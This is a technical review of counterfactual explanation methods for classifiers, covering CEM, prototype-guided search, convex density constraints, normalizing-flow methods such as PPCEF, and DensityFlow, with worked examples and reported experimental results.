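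CEM led LRP by about one invoice in 45. A reviewer doubted that the differences were statistically significant and remarked that the experts seemed to like everything the algorithm showed them. The reviewer was also unsure whether people are good at judging this kind of risk.

Dhurandhar and colleagues left out the autoencoder here because they considered every allowed combination of features reasonable. But a possible combination can still be rare among high-risk invoices, and the experiment did not test for that.

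The third experiment used brain scans of 147 autistic and 146 typical people. Each input was a 200 by 200 table of correlations in activity between brain regions. The classifier, a single-layer network, was right about 61% of the time, which Dhurandhar and colleagues say matched the best published results. They explained its decisions for ten people, five of whom it had classified as autistic.

In four of those five, the pertinent positives were mostly connections involving the visual network. In all five, the pertinent negatives tended to involve the default mode network, which includes parts of the frontal and parietal cortex. The pattern was reversed in the people classified as typical. Dhurandhar and colleagues found this consistent with earlier research on autism. LRP highlighted the visual network in only two of the five. A reviewer objected that the paper gave almost no detail on how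 the experts did the evaluation. Ten cases are also very few, and explanations of a classifier that is wrong for two people in five may reveal more about the classifier than about autism.

This experiment had no autoencoder because there was too little data to train one. A symmetric 200 by 200 table has 19,900 distinct correlations, and there were only 293 people. The penalty is therefore unavailable in the kind of case where a search can most easily move away from real inputs. The paper gives sensible reasons for leaving out the autoencoder, but a reviewer asked for a principled way to tell when one is needed, and the paper does not provide it.

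### Close to which data?

CEM's autoencoder learns from all classes without labels, so the penalty does not measure whether x' resembles the target class. Van Looveren and Klaise blame this for the false 3 described above.

The problem comes from the objective itself. The original input is usually a typical member of its own class, so the autoencoder already reconstructs it well. Small changes to it keep the elastic-net term low and tend to keep the reconstruction error low too. Only the hinge loss pushes the candidate towards another class, and changing a few well-chosen pixels may satisfy it. Van Looveren and Klaise add that the penalty does not consistently speed up the search, because it does not guide the search towards an interpretable result.

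### Low reconstruction error is not high density

The penalty is also an imperfect guide to the marginal density p(x). Training minimises the average reconstruction error over the data, so an autoencoder learns to reconstruct inputs accurately where data are common. *Neural Image Compression* (2023) describes the inverse correlation between reconstruction error and density as widely observed. But ordinary training does not make the error high where there are no data.

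Bouman and Heskes (2025) give a simple example in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*. Suppose every data point has two equal features, such as (1, 1) or (3, 3). An autoencoder can store the average of the two features and output it twice. It then rebuilds (1, 2) as (1.5, 1.5), and the squared error of 0.5 correctly marks the point as unusual. But it rebuilds (1000, 1000) with no error, however far that point is from the data.

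Real autoencoders can fail in similar ways. Bouman and Heskes trained one on images of the digits 0 and 1, with a two-dimensional latent space, and searched that space for an image with a low reconstruction error. They found a mixture of a 0 and a 1 with an error of 0.022, while the lowest error for any real digit in the training set was 1.61. With an autoencoder trained on 4, 5 and 7, they found an image resembling none of the three with an error of 0.014, compared with at least 8.47 for real digits. The failures did not appear in every run and depended on the choice of digits and the random starting point of training, so they are hard to rule out in advance. Mixtures of two classes matter particularly for counterfactuals, because the search moves from one class towards another and also favours inputs with a low error.

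A probability density avoids this problem because it must add up to 1 over all possible inputs, so raising it in one place lowers it elsewhere. Yoon, Noh and Park (2021) point out in *Autoencoding Under Normalization Constraints* that an ordinary autoencoder has no such limit. The one they trained on MNIST also rebuilt completely black images, characters from other alphabets and fragments of digits, although it failed on a picture of a shirt. Its ability to rebuild fragments is a problem for CEM, because CEM's pertinent positives are also fragments of digits. To prevent such reconstructions, Yoon and colleagues add a step during training in which they generate inputs that the autoencoder rebuilds well and raise the error on those unlike the data.

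For some autoencoders, theory says exactly what the error measures. Alain and Bengio (2012), in *What Regularized Auto-Encoders Learn from the Data Generating Distribution*, studied autoencoders that learn to remove a small amount of random noise with standard deviation σ. They proved that for an ideal autoencoder of this kind

AE(x) − x ≈ σ² · (slope of log p(x))

The reconstruction moves each input towards denser regions, by an amount that depends on the steepness of the log density. The reconstruction error is therefore small where the slope is close to zero, which happens both at the peaks of the density and at the bottom of a valley between two peaks. Alain and Bengio trained an autoencoder on points along a spiral and found that the error was close to zero both on the spiral and halfway between its arms.

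The two-class example from the first section shows how this affects a counterfactual. The classes have means of 0 and 4, and the classifier's boundary is at 1.5. The third column gives the squared error that the formula predicts, in units of σ⁴.

| x' | p(x') | Predicted squared error | True probability of target class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.074 | 1.05 | 12% |
| 2 | 0.054 | 0 | 50% |
| 2.34 | 0.063 | 0.71 | 80% |
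| 4 | 0.200 | below 0.001 | above 99.9% |
| 5.5 | 0.065 | 2.25 | above 99.9% |

The point 2 has the lowest density in the table and a predicted error of exactly zero. The penalty would pull a counterfactual from the boundary at 1.5 towards 2, where the two classes are equally likely, and then resist any further move towards the target class. The formula holds strictly only for small noise and an ideal autoencoder, and CEM's autoencoder may behave differently. But the review *Representation Learning* (2012) had already warned that a low reconstruction error does not imply a high estimated probability. Reconstruction error is still in use, and *Fair Recourse for All* describes it as one of the robust ways to compute plausibility.

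### Later versions

In *Model Agnostic Contrastive Explanations for Structured Data*, Dhurandhar, Pedapati and colleagues (2019) extended CEM to tabular data and to classifiers that provide only output probabilities. The search estimates the model's gradients by nudging the input in random directions and measuring how the output changes. With 50 random directions per step and 100 steps, a search needs at least 5,000 queries to the classifier.

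The new version also replaces the assumption that zero means no signal with a base value for each feature. The user can supply this value. Otherwise, it is the median for numeric features and the most common value for categorical ones. The method places categories on a scale from 0 to 1 by rarity, so three categories that occur 11, 6 and 1 times are placed at 0, 0.5 and 1.

A pertinent negative must then keep every feature at least as far from its base value as it was in the original input. This works against plausibility. If the median income is £30,000 and an applicant earns £25,000, the search can raise the income to £35,000 or more but not to £31,000, and it cannot replace a rare category with a more common one.

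In principle, the objective could remove the gap between reconstruction error and density, because it replaces the error with an estimate of the density itself, subtracting γ · p(x'). However, p(x') still ignores class. Dhurandhar and colleagues did not estimate a density in their experiments and set γ to 0, so their results on five datasets, with decision trees and random forests as classifiers, do not show whether a density term helps. Every pertinent negative was valid. A finance expert, who did not know which method had produced which explanation, found 39 of 50 pertinent negatives for a decision tree reasonable, compared with 15 of 50 for a substitute built from LIME.

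For colour images, *Generating Contrastive Explanations with Monotonic Attribute Functions* (Luss, Chen and colleagues, 2019) redefines an addition as adding a recognisable attribute, such as glasses or a smile, without removing existing ones. Brightening a pixel makes little sense as an addition when the background can be any colour, and could even make an object fade into it. The method also drops the reconstruction penalty and searches among the images that a generative model can produce.

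## How do class prototypes steer the search towards the target class?

Van Looveren and Klaise's method, released in 2019 and published in 2021, keeps CEM's objective but adds a term that pulls the candidate towards the prototype of another class. This term gives the search a direction, which CEM's autoencoder penalty does not.

### Building a prototype

The method needs a classifier, an encoder and a sample of the training data. It has five steps:

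1. The classifier labels every input in the sample. The sample does not need true labels.
2. The encoder turns each input into a point in the latent space.
3. For each class, the method finds the K members whose latent points lie nearest to that of the original input. The average of these K points is the class prototype.
4. Among the prototypes of the other classes, the method picks the one nearest to the encoded original.
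5. The search then minimises an objective that includes θ times the squared distance between the encoded candidate and this prototype.

For a class y, the prototype is

proto_y = (1/K) · Σ ENC(x_k), summed over the K nearest members of class y

If t is the class picked in step 4, the full objective is

c · L(x') + β · Σ|δᵢ| + Σδᵢ² + γ · ‖x' − AE(x')‖² + θ · ‖ENC(x') − proto_t‖²

The first four terms come from CEM, and γ can be 0. Here the hinge loss L compares the classifier's probabilities instead of its raw scores. Unlike CEM's search, this one can lower feature values as well as raise them, so it can erase strokes.

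Van Looveren and Klaise justify using the average by noting that a group's mean has the smallest average squared Euclidean distance to its members. The mean therefore summarizes a compact group well, but a spread-out group may have no members near its mean.

The classifier supplies the labels, so its mistakes affect the prototype. In the two-class example from the first section, the classifier's boundary is at 1.5, so it puts about 7% of the original class in the target class. The points it labels as the target class average 3.89, while the true mean is 4. This error is small, but it grows if K is small, as explained below.

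By default, the search moves towards the nearest class. In Seldon's *Counterfactuals guided by prototypes on MNIST*, the nearest class to one 7 is 9, and the nearest to one 9 is 4. The user can also name a target class, as the example does to turn the same 9 into a 7. If the user names no class, the method accepts any change of class, so a search that the prototype steers towards 9 may still end at an input that the classifier labels 4.

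### Data without an encoder

For data with few features, the method can use k-d trees instead of an encoder. A k-d tree splits the data one feature at a time, so a program can find near neighbours without checking every point. The method builds one tree per class from the raw inputs and finds the k-th nearest member of each class other than the original. The closest of these becomes the prototype, and the last term of the objective becomes θ · ‖x' − proto_t‖².

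This prototype is a single real input, not an average. The classifier already assigns it to another class, so at least one valid counterfactual exists, unless the user has locked a feature on which the prototype differs from the original input.

Both versions depend on distances, which are hard to define for categories such as levels of education. Van Looveren and Klaise objected to the rarity-based scale of Dhurandhar and colleagues because it does not reflect how categories relate to each other. They estimate the distances from data instead, in one of two ways. The first compares the classifier's decisions for people in each category. If it puts 30% of people with a bachelor's degree and 35% of people with a master's degree in the high-income class, the shares differ by 0.05 in that class and by 0.05 in the low-income class, so the distance between the two degrees is 0.1. The second compares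 the distributions of the remaining features for people in each category.

The method then places the categories on a plane, roughly preserving the distances between them, and gives each category a number equal to its distance from one extreme category. This produced a sensible order for education levels in census data. However, two categories at the same distance from the extreme one get the same number, even if they are far apart.

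### Searching without the classifier's gradients

If the user can only query the classifier, the search has to estimate the gradient of the prediction loss by raising and lowering each feature slightly and requesting a prediction each time. For a 28 by 28 pixel MNIST image, this takes 28 · 28 · 2 = 1,568 predictions per gradient step.

The prototype term depends on the encoder, not the classifier, so the search can calculate its gradient exactly without any predictions. If this term alone can move the candidate across the decision boundary, the search can drop the prediction loss and needs only one prediction per step, to check whether the class has changed. In a test by Van Looveren and Klaise on a laptop, 100 steps took 54.64 seconds with numerical gradients and 0.53 seconds without the prediction loss.

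The classifier also has to label the sample once. Labelling all 60,000 MNIST training images would take about as many predictions as 38 numerical gradient steps.

Without the prediction loss, nothing pushes the candidate further if it stops short of the boundary. The Alibi library's implementation, Seldon's *Source code for alibi.explainers.cfproto*, then returns no counterfactual and logs a warning.

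### How far the prototype pulls

A one-dimensional example shows the effect of θ. Suppose the encoder leaves inputs unchanged, the cost is just the squared change, and the prototype is 4 away. The search minimises

δ² + θ · (δ − 4)²

and the minimum is at δ = 4θ/(1 + θ). With θ = 1, the candidate moves 2, which is halfway to the prototype. With θ = 100, it moves 3.96. A large θ might therefore seem to guarantee a counterfactual very close to the prototype.

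The prototype guides the search but does not determine where it ends, because the method, like CEM, returns the valid iterate with the lowest elastic-net penalty. In the two-class example, with the prototype at 4, θ = 10 and a step size of 0.01, simple gradient descent from 0 moves towards 3.64. Its first three steps reach 0.80, 1.42 and 1.91. Later steps move further from 0, so the method returns 1.91, the first point past the boundary at 1.5. The true probability of the target class is 41% at 1.91. A smaller step size would produce a point closer to 1.5, where the true probability is only 12%.

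*Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (2022) argues that methods that look for the smallest change tend to stop just over the decision boundary, where inputs are often not representative of either class.

The path makes a bigger difference with more than one feature. Consider again the house whose owner adds bedrooms but no floor area. Suppose both features are 0 for the original house and average 4 in the target class, where they vary independently with standard deviation 1. If the classifier uses only the number of bedrooms and has its boundary at 1.5, the plain search raises bedrooms to 1.5 and leaves floor area at 0. The prototype pulls equally on both features, so the search crosses the boundary with both at about 1.5. That house is about 130 times as likely in the target class as the one from the plain search, although it is still far from typical.

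Alibi's documentation page *Counterfactuals Guided by Prototypes* describes an optional filter that does constrain the endpoint. The filter gives each candidate a trust score, which is its distance to the original class's prototype divided by its distance to the new class's prototype, and rejects candidates that score below a threshold. If the original class's prototype is at 0 and the new class's is at 4, a threshold of 1 rejects everything below 2. A threshold of 2 rejects everything below 2.67, the point at which the target class has a true probability of 94%. The default threshold is 0, which switches the filter off.

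### What the prototype term adds

Van Looveren and Klaise tested six versions of the objective on MNIST. They took 50 test digits from each of the ten classes and ran each search with three random seeds, which gave 1,500 counterfactuals per version. Each prototype was the average of the five nearest encodings. All versions included the elastic-net penalty, and the table shows the other terms in each. Lower IM1 and IM2 scores are better.

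| Terms besides the elastic-net cost | IM1 | IM2 | Seconds | Gradient steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction loss | 1.56 | 0.165 | 13.06 | 5,158 |
| Prediction loss, autoencoder penalty | 1.36 | 0.160 | 8.40 | 2,380 |
| Prediction loss, prototype | 1.16 | 0.109 | 3.06 | 835 |
| Prediction loss, autoencoder penalty, prototype | 1.21 | 0.126 | 2.31 | 497 |
| Prototype | 1.10 | 0.110 | 1.93 | 777 |
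| Autoencoder penalty, prototype | 1.19 | 0.127 | 4.01 | 1,116 |

The prototype improved IM1 twice as much as the autoencoder penalty did, even though the penalty directly reduces a reconstruction error. Removing the prediction loss improved IM1 a little further. The differences are many times larger than the reported confidence intervals of about ±0.02, but each set of 1,500 counterfactuals comes from only 500 digits, so those intervals are too narrow if they treat the seeds as independent.

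The speed comparison depends on c, the weight on the prediction loss. According to Van Looveren and Klaise, the plain search spends most of its time finding a suitable value for c. If c is too small, the elastic-net penalty cancels every change, and if it is too large, the changes are no longer sparse. A better starting value might have made the plain search faster. The choice of c matters less with a prototype, which can move the candidate even when c is badly set.

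The paper's appendix describes a separate test that does not rely on autoencoders. Van Looveren and Klaise generated about 5,000 counterfactuals with each version and compared them with real digits from the same class, using features from the classifier's last hidden layer. In classes with enough examples, the test mostly rejected the two versions without a prototype. When they pooled the classes, it seldom rejected the plain search, because most of that search's counterfactuals still looked like the original digits and so together resembled MNIST as a whole.

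In this test, the prototype also affected which class the search ended in. With the prediction loss and the autoencoder penalty, 52% of the counterfactuals were 8s and only eight of 5,377 were 1s. When a prototype replaced the penalty, the share of 8s fell to 12%.

The second experiment used the Breast Cancer Wisconsin dataset, which has 30 measurements of cell nuclei for classifying tumours as malignant or benign. The method found prototypes with k-d trees. Adding the prototype reduced IM1 from 2.07 to 0.94, IM2 from 0.765 to 0.147, and the search time from 2.68 to 0.35 seconds. Then removing the prediction loss gave an IM1 of 0.88 in 0.22 seconds. These gains are larger than on MNIST, but the counterfactuals came from only 19 test cases with five seeds each, and those cases were the last rows of the dataset rather than a random sample.

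### The cost in sparsity

As expected, the plain search made the smallest changes on both datasets, because the elastic-net penalty is the only term weighed against its prediction loss. Adding a prototype made the changes larger. On MNIST, the prototype alone increased them less than the autoencoder penalty did, but this advantage shrank as K grew.

The breast cancer results suggest that some of the extra changes made by the prototype searches are useful. The 30 measurements are the mean, error and worst value of ten attributes, such as radius and texture. The prototype searches tended to change several measurements of the same attribute, while the plain search changed fewer measurements but spread them over more attributes relative to the number changed. Van Looveren and Klaise point out that if the worst radius increases, the mean radius should usually increase too.

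### Choosing K, θ and the encoder

K affects how typical the prototype is of the target class. When K is small, the K members of the target class nearest the original input tend to lie close to the decision boundary. In the two-class example, with a sample of 1,000 inputs split evenly between the classes, the five nearest inputs that the classifier assigns to the target class would average about 1.54. The true probability of the target class there is only 14%, so most of the five would be mislabelled members of the original class. A larger sample with the same K would bring the prototype even closer to the boundary. The problem is probably milder in a latent space with many dimensions, where data are sparser and the nearest neighbours lie further away.

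On MNIST, Van Looveren and Klaise tested prototypes that averaged K = 2, 5 or 20 examples, or the whole class. Plausibility scores improved at first as K increased, which they attribute to the prototype including more examples away from the boundary. Scores got worse when the prototype averaged the whole class, which they attribute to examples close to other classes. However, Alibi averages the whole class by default when there is an encoder, although the paper used K = 5 and the documentation's example uses 20. In Seldon's MNIST example, a small K produced counterfactuals that looked more like the original and less like an average member of the new class.

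The MNIST experiment used a weight θ of 200 on the prototype term, or 100 when combined with the autoencoder penalty. Alibi's documentation suggests 100 with an encoder and uses 10 in its example with k-d trees. The default is 0, which turns the prototype term off.

Van Looveren and Klaise report that a wide range of θ, from 10 to 200, worked well on the breast cancer data. That result may not extend to searches with an encoder, because the effect of θ then depends on the scale of the latent space. An autoencoder could double every number in its latent space and halve them in the decoder without changing any reconstruction. The prototype term would become four times as large, so θ = 50 would have the effect that θ = 200 had before.

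θ can also be too small to have any effect. Seldon's code subtracts the full β from every change at each step, as in CEM's published formula. With β = 0.1, a step size of 0.01 and a prototype 4 away, θ = 1 would move the candidate by 0.08 in the first step, and the subtraction would set it back to 0. In this example, the search cannot leave the original input unless θ is above 1.25 or another term helps.

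The encoder is the hardest requirement to meet, since someone has to train it. On MNIST, Van Looveren and Klaise reused the half of the penalty term's autoencoder that compresses an image into a 14 by 14 map. Each number in the map describes a small patch of the image, so the map probably still depends on where the strokes are. Averaging such maps for digits with different slants may blur them much as averaging pixels would. This is a reason to average only a few similar digits, and it may help explain why using the whole class worked less well.

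### Cases where a prototype misleads

Some classes have several clusters, with the mean in the gap between them. Suppose the original input is at (0, 0) and the target class has two equal clusters around (4, 4) and (4, −4), both with standard deviation 1. The class mean is (4, 0), where the density is about 1,500 times lower than at the centre of either cluster. If the classifier's boundary is at 1.5 on the first feature, a search towards this mean returns a point near (1.5, 0). A search towards the upper cluster returns a point near (1.5, 1.5), where the target class's density is about 65 times as high.

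A small K usually avoids this, because the nearest members tend to come from one cluster. It does not help in this example because the original input is equally far from both clusters, so the nearest members come from both. Alibi can also use the k-th nearest encoding instead of an average, which guarantees that the prototype is the encoding of a real input.

Using a single example creates a different risk, because it may be an outlier. The k-d tree version always uses one example, which in Alibi is the nearest by default. If a data-entry error has given an expensive house the floor area of a cheap one, that house is likely to be the nearest expensive neighbour of many cheap houses. The search would then copy the error. A larger k skips this house but may select another unusual one. Averaging five examples would reduce the effect of the error to a fifth.

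A poor encoder can make the prototype term useless even if the autoencoder reconstructs the data perfectly. Suppose again that the two features are always equal in the data, but that the autoencoder stores only the first feature and outputs it twice. If the original is (1, 1) and the prototype is the encoding of (3, 3), then (3, 1) and (3, 3) both have a prototype loss of zero, but (3, 1) is closer to the original. The search would therefore select (3, 1) over (3, 3), even though its features are unequal. The autoencoder penalty would penalize (3, 1), because the autoencoder reconstructs it as (3, 3), with a squared error of 4. Combining the two terms may therefore be worthwhile with an untested encoder, although it slightly worsened the scores on MNIST.

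*Conditional Generative Models for Counterfactual Explanations* (Van Looveren, Klaise and colleagues, 2021) reports a failure of the prototype method by its own inventors. It compares the method with a new generative one on a dataset of 5,000 heartbeats from one patient with severe heart failure, using a classifier that separated normal from abnormal heartbeats with 99% accuracy. The prototype method's counterfactuals stayed among the heartbeats of the original class, and the changes often resembled adversarial perturbations.

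They measured the gap between counterfactuals and real heartbeats with the squared maximum mean discrepancy, which is lower when two sets of data are more alike. Over both classes together, the prototype method scored 0.027 and the generative method 0.035. Within the normal class, the prototype method scored 0.22 and the generative method 0.096, and within the abnormal class they scored 0.21 and 0.15. The prototype method was better at staying close to the data as a whole but worse at reaching the right class, even though its prototype term is meant to steer the search there.

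A search that stops just past the boundary would produce this pattern. The abnormal class also combined four types of heartbeat, so its mean may have matched none of them. Van Looveren and colleagues did not test either explanation, and they had an interest in showing that the new method was better.

### From a pull to a hard limit

Later methods have reused the prototype. *Causality-based Counterfactual Explanation for Classification Models* (2021) adopts almost the same loss, with an encoder and an average of the K nearest encodings, mainly to speed up the search. It therefore also has to balance the prototype term against the others. *FCA-Guided Counterfactual Explanations for Multi-Modal Breast Cancer Diagnosis* (2026) notes that such weighted objectives are sensitive to how the user tunes them.

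A hard constraint avoids the weight by ruling out every candidate that is too far from the prototype. Salazar, Denton and Salleb-Aouissi (2022), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Support Vector Machine Models*, do this for linear support vector machines, which separate two classes with a flat boundary and a margin on either side. They look for the closest x' that lies beyond the margin and satisfies

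|x'ᵢ − vᵢ| ≤ ε for every feature i

where v is the prototype of the target class. The allowed region is a box around the prototype. In the two-class example, a prototype at 4 and ε = 1 would allow only points from 3 to 5, so the counterfactual would be 3, where the target class has a true probability of 98%. Unlike the prototype loss, the box constrains the endpoint itself.

The user still has to choose ε. The box has no effect if ε is too large. If ε is too small, the search has to change almost every feature, and the problem may have no solution. For example, if Alice, the loan applicant in the first section, is ten years older than the prototype borrower and ε allows a difference of only five, no change to her other features can satisfy the constraint. A single ε also requires features on comparable scales, since a difference of 5 is small for blood glucose but large for body mass index.

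Salazar and colleagues tested the box constraint on medical data from diabetes patients. One of their measures was the largest difference in percentile rank, on any feature, between each counterfactual and the most similar real patient. The average was 24.13 without the box and 24.35 with it, so the constraint did not bring the counterfactuals closer to real patients, possibly because the box was too wide.

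Artelt and Hammer (2021), in *Convex optimization for actionable & plausible counterfactual explanations*, require the counterfactual to be a mixture of several prototypes. The search adjusts the mixture weights instead of the features. If the weights are non-negative and add up to 1, the result lies in the convex hull of the prototypes, which is the smallest region that contains them and the line segment between any two of its points. This constraint keeps the optimisation problem convex for many standard classifiers, so a solver can find the best solution efficiently.

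Artelt and Hammer prove that such a counterfactual reaches a chosen minimum density, provided that every point in the hull does. This condition is demanding. For example, prototypes at 4 and 10, the centres of the two clusters in an earlier example, have a hull that includes 7, where there are hardly any data. The proof also requires that the search never reduce a weight, so if the original input's weights already add up to 1, the search cannot change anything. Requiring the new weights to be non-negative and add up to 1 would be enough.

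## How can the density of the target class be estimated and enforced directly?

A prototype pulls the search towards the target class but does not set a minimum for how typical the result must be. A density floor does. Artelt and Hammer (2020), in *Convex Density Constraints for Computing Plausible Counterfactual Explanations*, define a plausible counterfactual as the solution to this problem:

minimise d(x, x') subject to f(x') = y' and p(x'|y') ≥ δ

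The classifier must assign x' to the target class, and the target-class density p(x'|y') must be at least δ. Like the box around a prototype, this minimum density is a hard constraint, so it needs no weight in the objective. But p(x'|y') has to come from a model fitted to data, and most such models create many local minima in the search.

### A Gaussian class turns the floor into an ellipsoid

Artelt and Hammer avoid local minima by using Gaussian (normal) distributions. The points where a Gaussian's density reaches a given floor form a solid ellipsoid around its mean. For a class with mean μ, covariance matrix Σ and n features, taking logarithms turns the floor into

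(x' − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x' − μ) ≤ −2 log δ − n log(2π) − log det Σ

An ellipsoid is convex, meaning the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. If the distance is also convex, and so is the classifier's target region, as it is for a linear classifier with two classes, a solver can efficiently find the closest counterfactual or show that none exists.

In the two-class example, the target class has mean 4 and standard deviation 1. With a density floor of 0.1295, the right-hand side is 2.25, so x' must lie between 2.5 and 5.5. The counterfactual for an input at 0 therefore moves from 1.5 to 2.5, and the true probability of the target class rises from 12% to 88%.

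Many classes have several clusters, so Artelt and Hammer fit a Gaussian mixture, which is a weighted sum of Gaussians. The region where this sum is above a given floor is not always convex, so they replace the sum with its largest term. The largest term never exceeds the sum, so any point where it meets the floor also meets the floor under the full mixture. They then solve one convex problem per Gaussian and keep the closest result. For a class split equally between clusters at 4 and 10, a floor of 0.1 allows points from 2.82 to 5.18 and from 8.82 to 11.18. This excludes the gap around 7, which the convex hull of two prototypes would include.

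Artelt and Hammer set the density threshold δ to the median density of the target class's training examples. This is strict, since half of those examples fall below it. In the single-cluster example, the median density is 0.318 and the counterfactual moves to 3.33, where the true probability of the target class is 99.5%.

They also prove that the classifier can become irrelevant. If it correctly labels the nearest point above the density floor, the validity condition has no effect, so all such classifiers have the same counterfactual. With a floor of 0.1295, classifiers with boundaries at 0.5, 1.5 and 2.4 would all get 2.5, so the counterfactual would not show where each boundary lies.

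Artelt and Hammer tested the density floor on five small datasets, with softmax regression and decision trees as classifiers. In every case, the floor raised the median log-density of the counterfactuals but also made the changes larger. For softmax regression on a wine dataset, the log-density rose from −82 to −38, but the distance from the original grew from 5.2 to 49.6. On house prices, the distance nearly doubled for a gain of only 1.4 in log-density. They measured density with a separate estimator rather than the mixture that constrained the search, which makes the gains more credible. They judged images of digits only by eye and left a user study for later.

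The convex approach covers linear models and decision trees but not neural networks. The user also has to decide how many Gaussians to try, and Gaussian mixtures are hard to fit to data with many features.

### Latent spaces and paths through the data

Some methods look for dense regions without calculating a density for the target class. Joshi, Koyejo and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Realistic Individual Recourse and Actionable Explanations in Black-Box Decision Making Systems*, model the data distribution and look for the smallest set of changes within it that improves a person's outcome. Later papers call the method REVISE. It searches the latent space of a variational autoencoder, an autoencoder whose training makes its latent points follow a simple distribution, so that typical latent points decode to realistic inputs. If G is the decoder, the search minimises

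loss(f(G(z)), y') + λ · d(x, G(z))

over latent points z. Every candidate is an output of the decoder, which rules out many unrealistic inputs. But the objective contains no floor, and a latent point between two classes still decodes to something. The blend of a 0 and a 1 that Bouman and Heskes found came from a search of this kind.

FACE, which Poyiadzi, Sokol and colleagues published in 2020, uses only real examples. It builds a graph that links training examples close to each other, and a density estimate can set the weights on the links. FACE then finds the shortest path from the original input to an example with the desired label, which gives the person a series of intermediate goals ending in a real case. Artelt and Hammer consider the restriction to training examples a major drawback when data are sparse. In their 2021 paper, they add that FACE assumes a person can always move from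 one example to a nearby one. But a path might require a borrower to become a year younger at each step.

Newer methods estimate density but treat it as one goal among several. *FCx* (Markou, Kalogeraki and Gunopulos, 2026) trains a variational autoencoder to output counterfactuals and adds the local outlier factor to its loss. It calculates this factor in the latent space because density-based techniques work better with fewer dimensions. As defined there, the factor compares the generated counterfactuals with one another, so a group crowded into an otherwise empty region could still score well.

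The adversarial random forest that Dandl and colleagues use is better suited to tables that mix numbers and categories. In each round of training, the leaves generate more realistic synthetic rows, until the forest can no longer distinguish them from real ones. The features are then roughly independent within each leaf, so the density is a weighted sum, over the leaves, of products of one-feature densities. Dandl and colleagues include the classifier's prediction as an extra feature, which lets them sample rows that are likely to receive the desired prediction. The search balances density against distance and sparsity and returns a set of counterfactuals with different trade-offs, without requiring a minimum density.

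### Exact densities from normalizing flows

A normalizing flow can fit much more complicated shapes than a Gaussian mixture. Its reversible steps f₁ to f_K, which may depend on the class y, turn a point z from a simple distribution into x. The density at x follows from how much each step stretches space:

log p(x|y) = log p(z) − Σ log |det(∂f_k/∂z_{k−1})|

Suppose a single step turns z into x = 4 + 2z, where z has a standard normal distribution. The point x = 6 comes from z = 1, where the density is 0.242. The step spreads the points over twice the width, so the density at x = 6 is half of 0.242, or 0.121.

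Wielopolski, Furman and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistically Plausible Counterfactual Explanations with Normalizing Flows*, train one such flow on all classes, with the class as an extra input. Their method, PPCEF, replaces the two constraints with penalties:

d(x, x') + λ · [ max(0.5 + ε − p(y'|x'), 0) + max(δ − p(x'|y'), 0) ]

Each penalty falls to zero once its constraint holds, so when all the constraints hold, only the distance is left to minimize. The floor δ is again the median density. The classifier must be differentiable but can be a neural network.

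When Wielopolski and colleagues replaced the validity penalty with the usual cross-entropy loss, which keeps rewarding higher confidence, the average change on HELOC, a credit-risk dataset with 23 features, grew from 0.85 to 1.91. They also tested the weight λ on two datasets, where fewer than half of the counterfactuals were valid with λ = 1, compared with at least 95% with λ = 2.

The main PPCEF experiments covered seven datasets of numeric features. With logistic regression as the classifier, at least 99% of PPCEF's counterfactuals reached the median density floor on every dataset. Van Looveren and Klaise's prototype method never exceeded 49%. Artelt and Hammer's method never exceeded 40% and found no counterfactuals on HELOC. This comparison probably favours PPCEF, because the floor appears to come from the same flow that guides its search. A counterfactual can meet the density floor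 under Artelt and Hammer's mixture and still miss it under the flow.

The local outlier factor, for which values near 1 are normal, does not depend on the flow. On digit images with 64 features, it averaged 1.12 for PPCEF, 1.09 for the prototype method and 1.69 for Artelt and Hammer's method. PPCEF changed the digits about three times as much as the prototype method did, but it processed the whole test set in 9 seconds rather than 1,946.

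An earlier method, *CeFlow* (2023), instead uses a flow to generate the counterfactual. It changes the input's latent point and runs the flow's steps on the result. The steps are reversible, so encoding and decoding lose no information, unlike with an autoencoder. But Tan and colleagues point out that CeFlow has no explicit mechanism for avoiding low-density regions.

### Why density should help when the classifier changes

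Kostrzewa, Zieba and Stefanowski (2026), in *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations*, give the example of a loan applicant who learns that saving a certain amount would get the loan approved. By the time the applicant has saved it, the bank may have retrained its model, and the new model may still reject the application. A counterfactual is robust to model change if it stays valid in such cases.

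A density floor should help because data constrain a classifier only where there are data. In the sparse area between two classes, the boundary can move far with little effect on accuracy, so equally good classifiers put it in different places. A search for the smallest change stops right at one of these boundaries. In the two-class example, moving the boundary from 1.5 to 1.6 invalidates the plain counterfactual, while the counterfactual at 2.5 remains valid until the boundary passes 2.5.

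Tan and colleagues turn this into a bound. Suppose that a set of plausible classifiers gives x' an average score of μ for the target class, with variance σ², and that a classifier accepts x' if its score exceeds t. If μ is greater than t, the share of classifiers that reject x' is at most

σ² / (σ² + (μ − t)²)

With μ = 0.7 and t = 0.5, at most half of the classifiers reject x' if the standard deviation is 0.2, and at most a fifth if it is 0.1. The bound has no density term. Tan and colleagues assume that classifiers disagree less where the target class is denser. This held in their data, though the correlations were weak.

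Counterfactuals constrained by density alone can often fail on newly trained classifiers. Kostrzewa and colleagues tested PPCEF's counterfactuals on 30 new neural networks, trained on samples of data that the original classifier had not seen. On HELOC, 99.7% of the counterfactuals were valid for the original classifier, but on average they were valid for only 65% of the new networks. With logistic regression, the figure was 42%.

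A likely reason is that the HELOC classes overlap. The classifiers are only about 70% accurate, so a point can have high density under the target class and still lie close to the decision boundary. PPCEF's validity penalty also stops applying as soon as the class changes, so nothing pushes the counterfactual further from the boundary once it reaches the density threshold.

### DensityFlow's noise class

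Tan and colleagues' method, DensityFlow, looks for counterfactuals that several different classifiers accept. It trains a density estimator and a generator together.

The estimator is a neural classifier with one extra class. For a problem with K classes, it learns to assign real examples to classes 1 to K, and to assign points drawn uniformly from a box around the data to class K + 1, the noise class. Learning a density by telling data from noise is known as noise contrastive estimation. The density comes from the classifier's scores, z₁ to z_{K+1}, in three steps:

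1. A classifier that minimises cross-entropy perfectly outputs the true probability of each class. By Bayes' rule, the probability of class k is proportional to π_k · p(x|k), where π_k is the class's share of the training points.
2. With a softmax output, the ratio of two class probabilities is e raised to the difference between their scores. The difference between the scores for class k and the noise class is therefore the logarithm of π_k · p(x|k) / (π_{K+1} · p_noise(x)).
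3. Splitting up the logarithm gives

z_k − z_{K+1} = log p(x|k) + log(π_k/π_{K+1}) − log p_noise(x)

Uniform noise has the same density everywhere in the box, so the last two terms are constant. The score difference, which Tan and colleagues call S, therefore equals log p(x|k) plus a constant, so any change to x that raises S also raises the density of class k.

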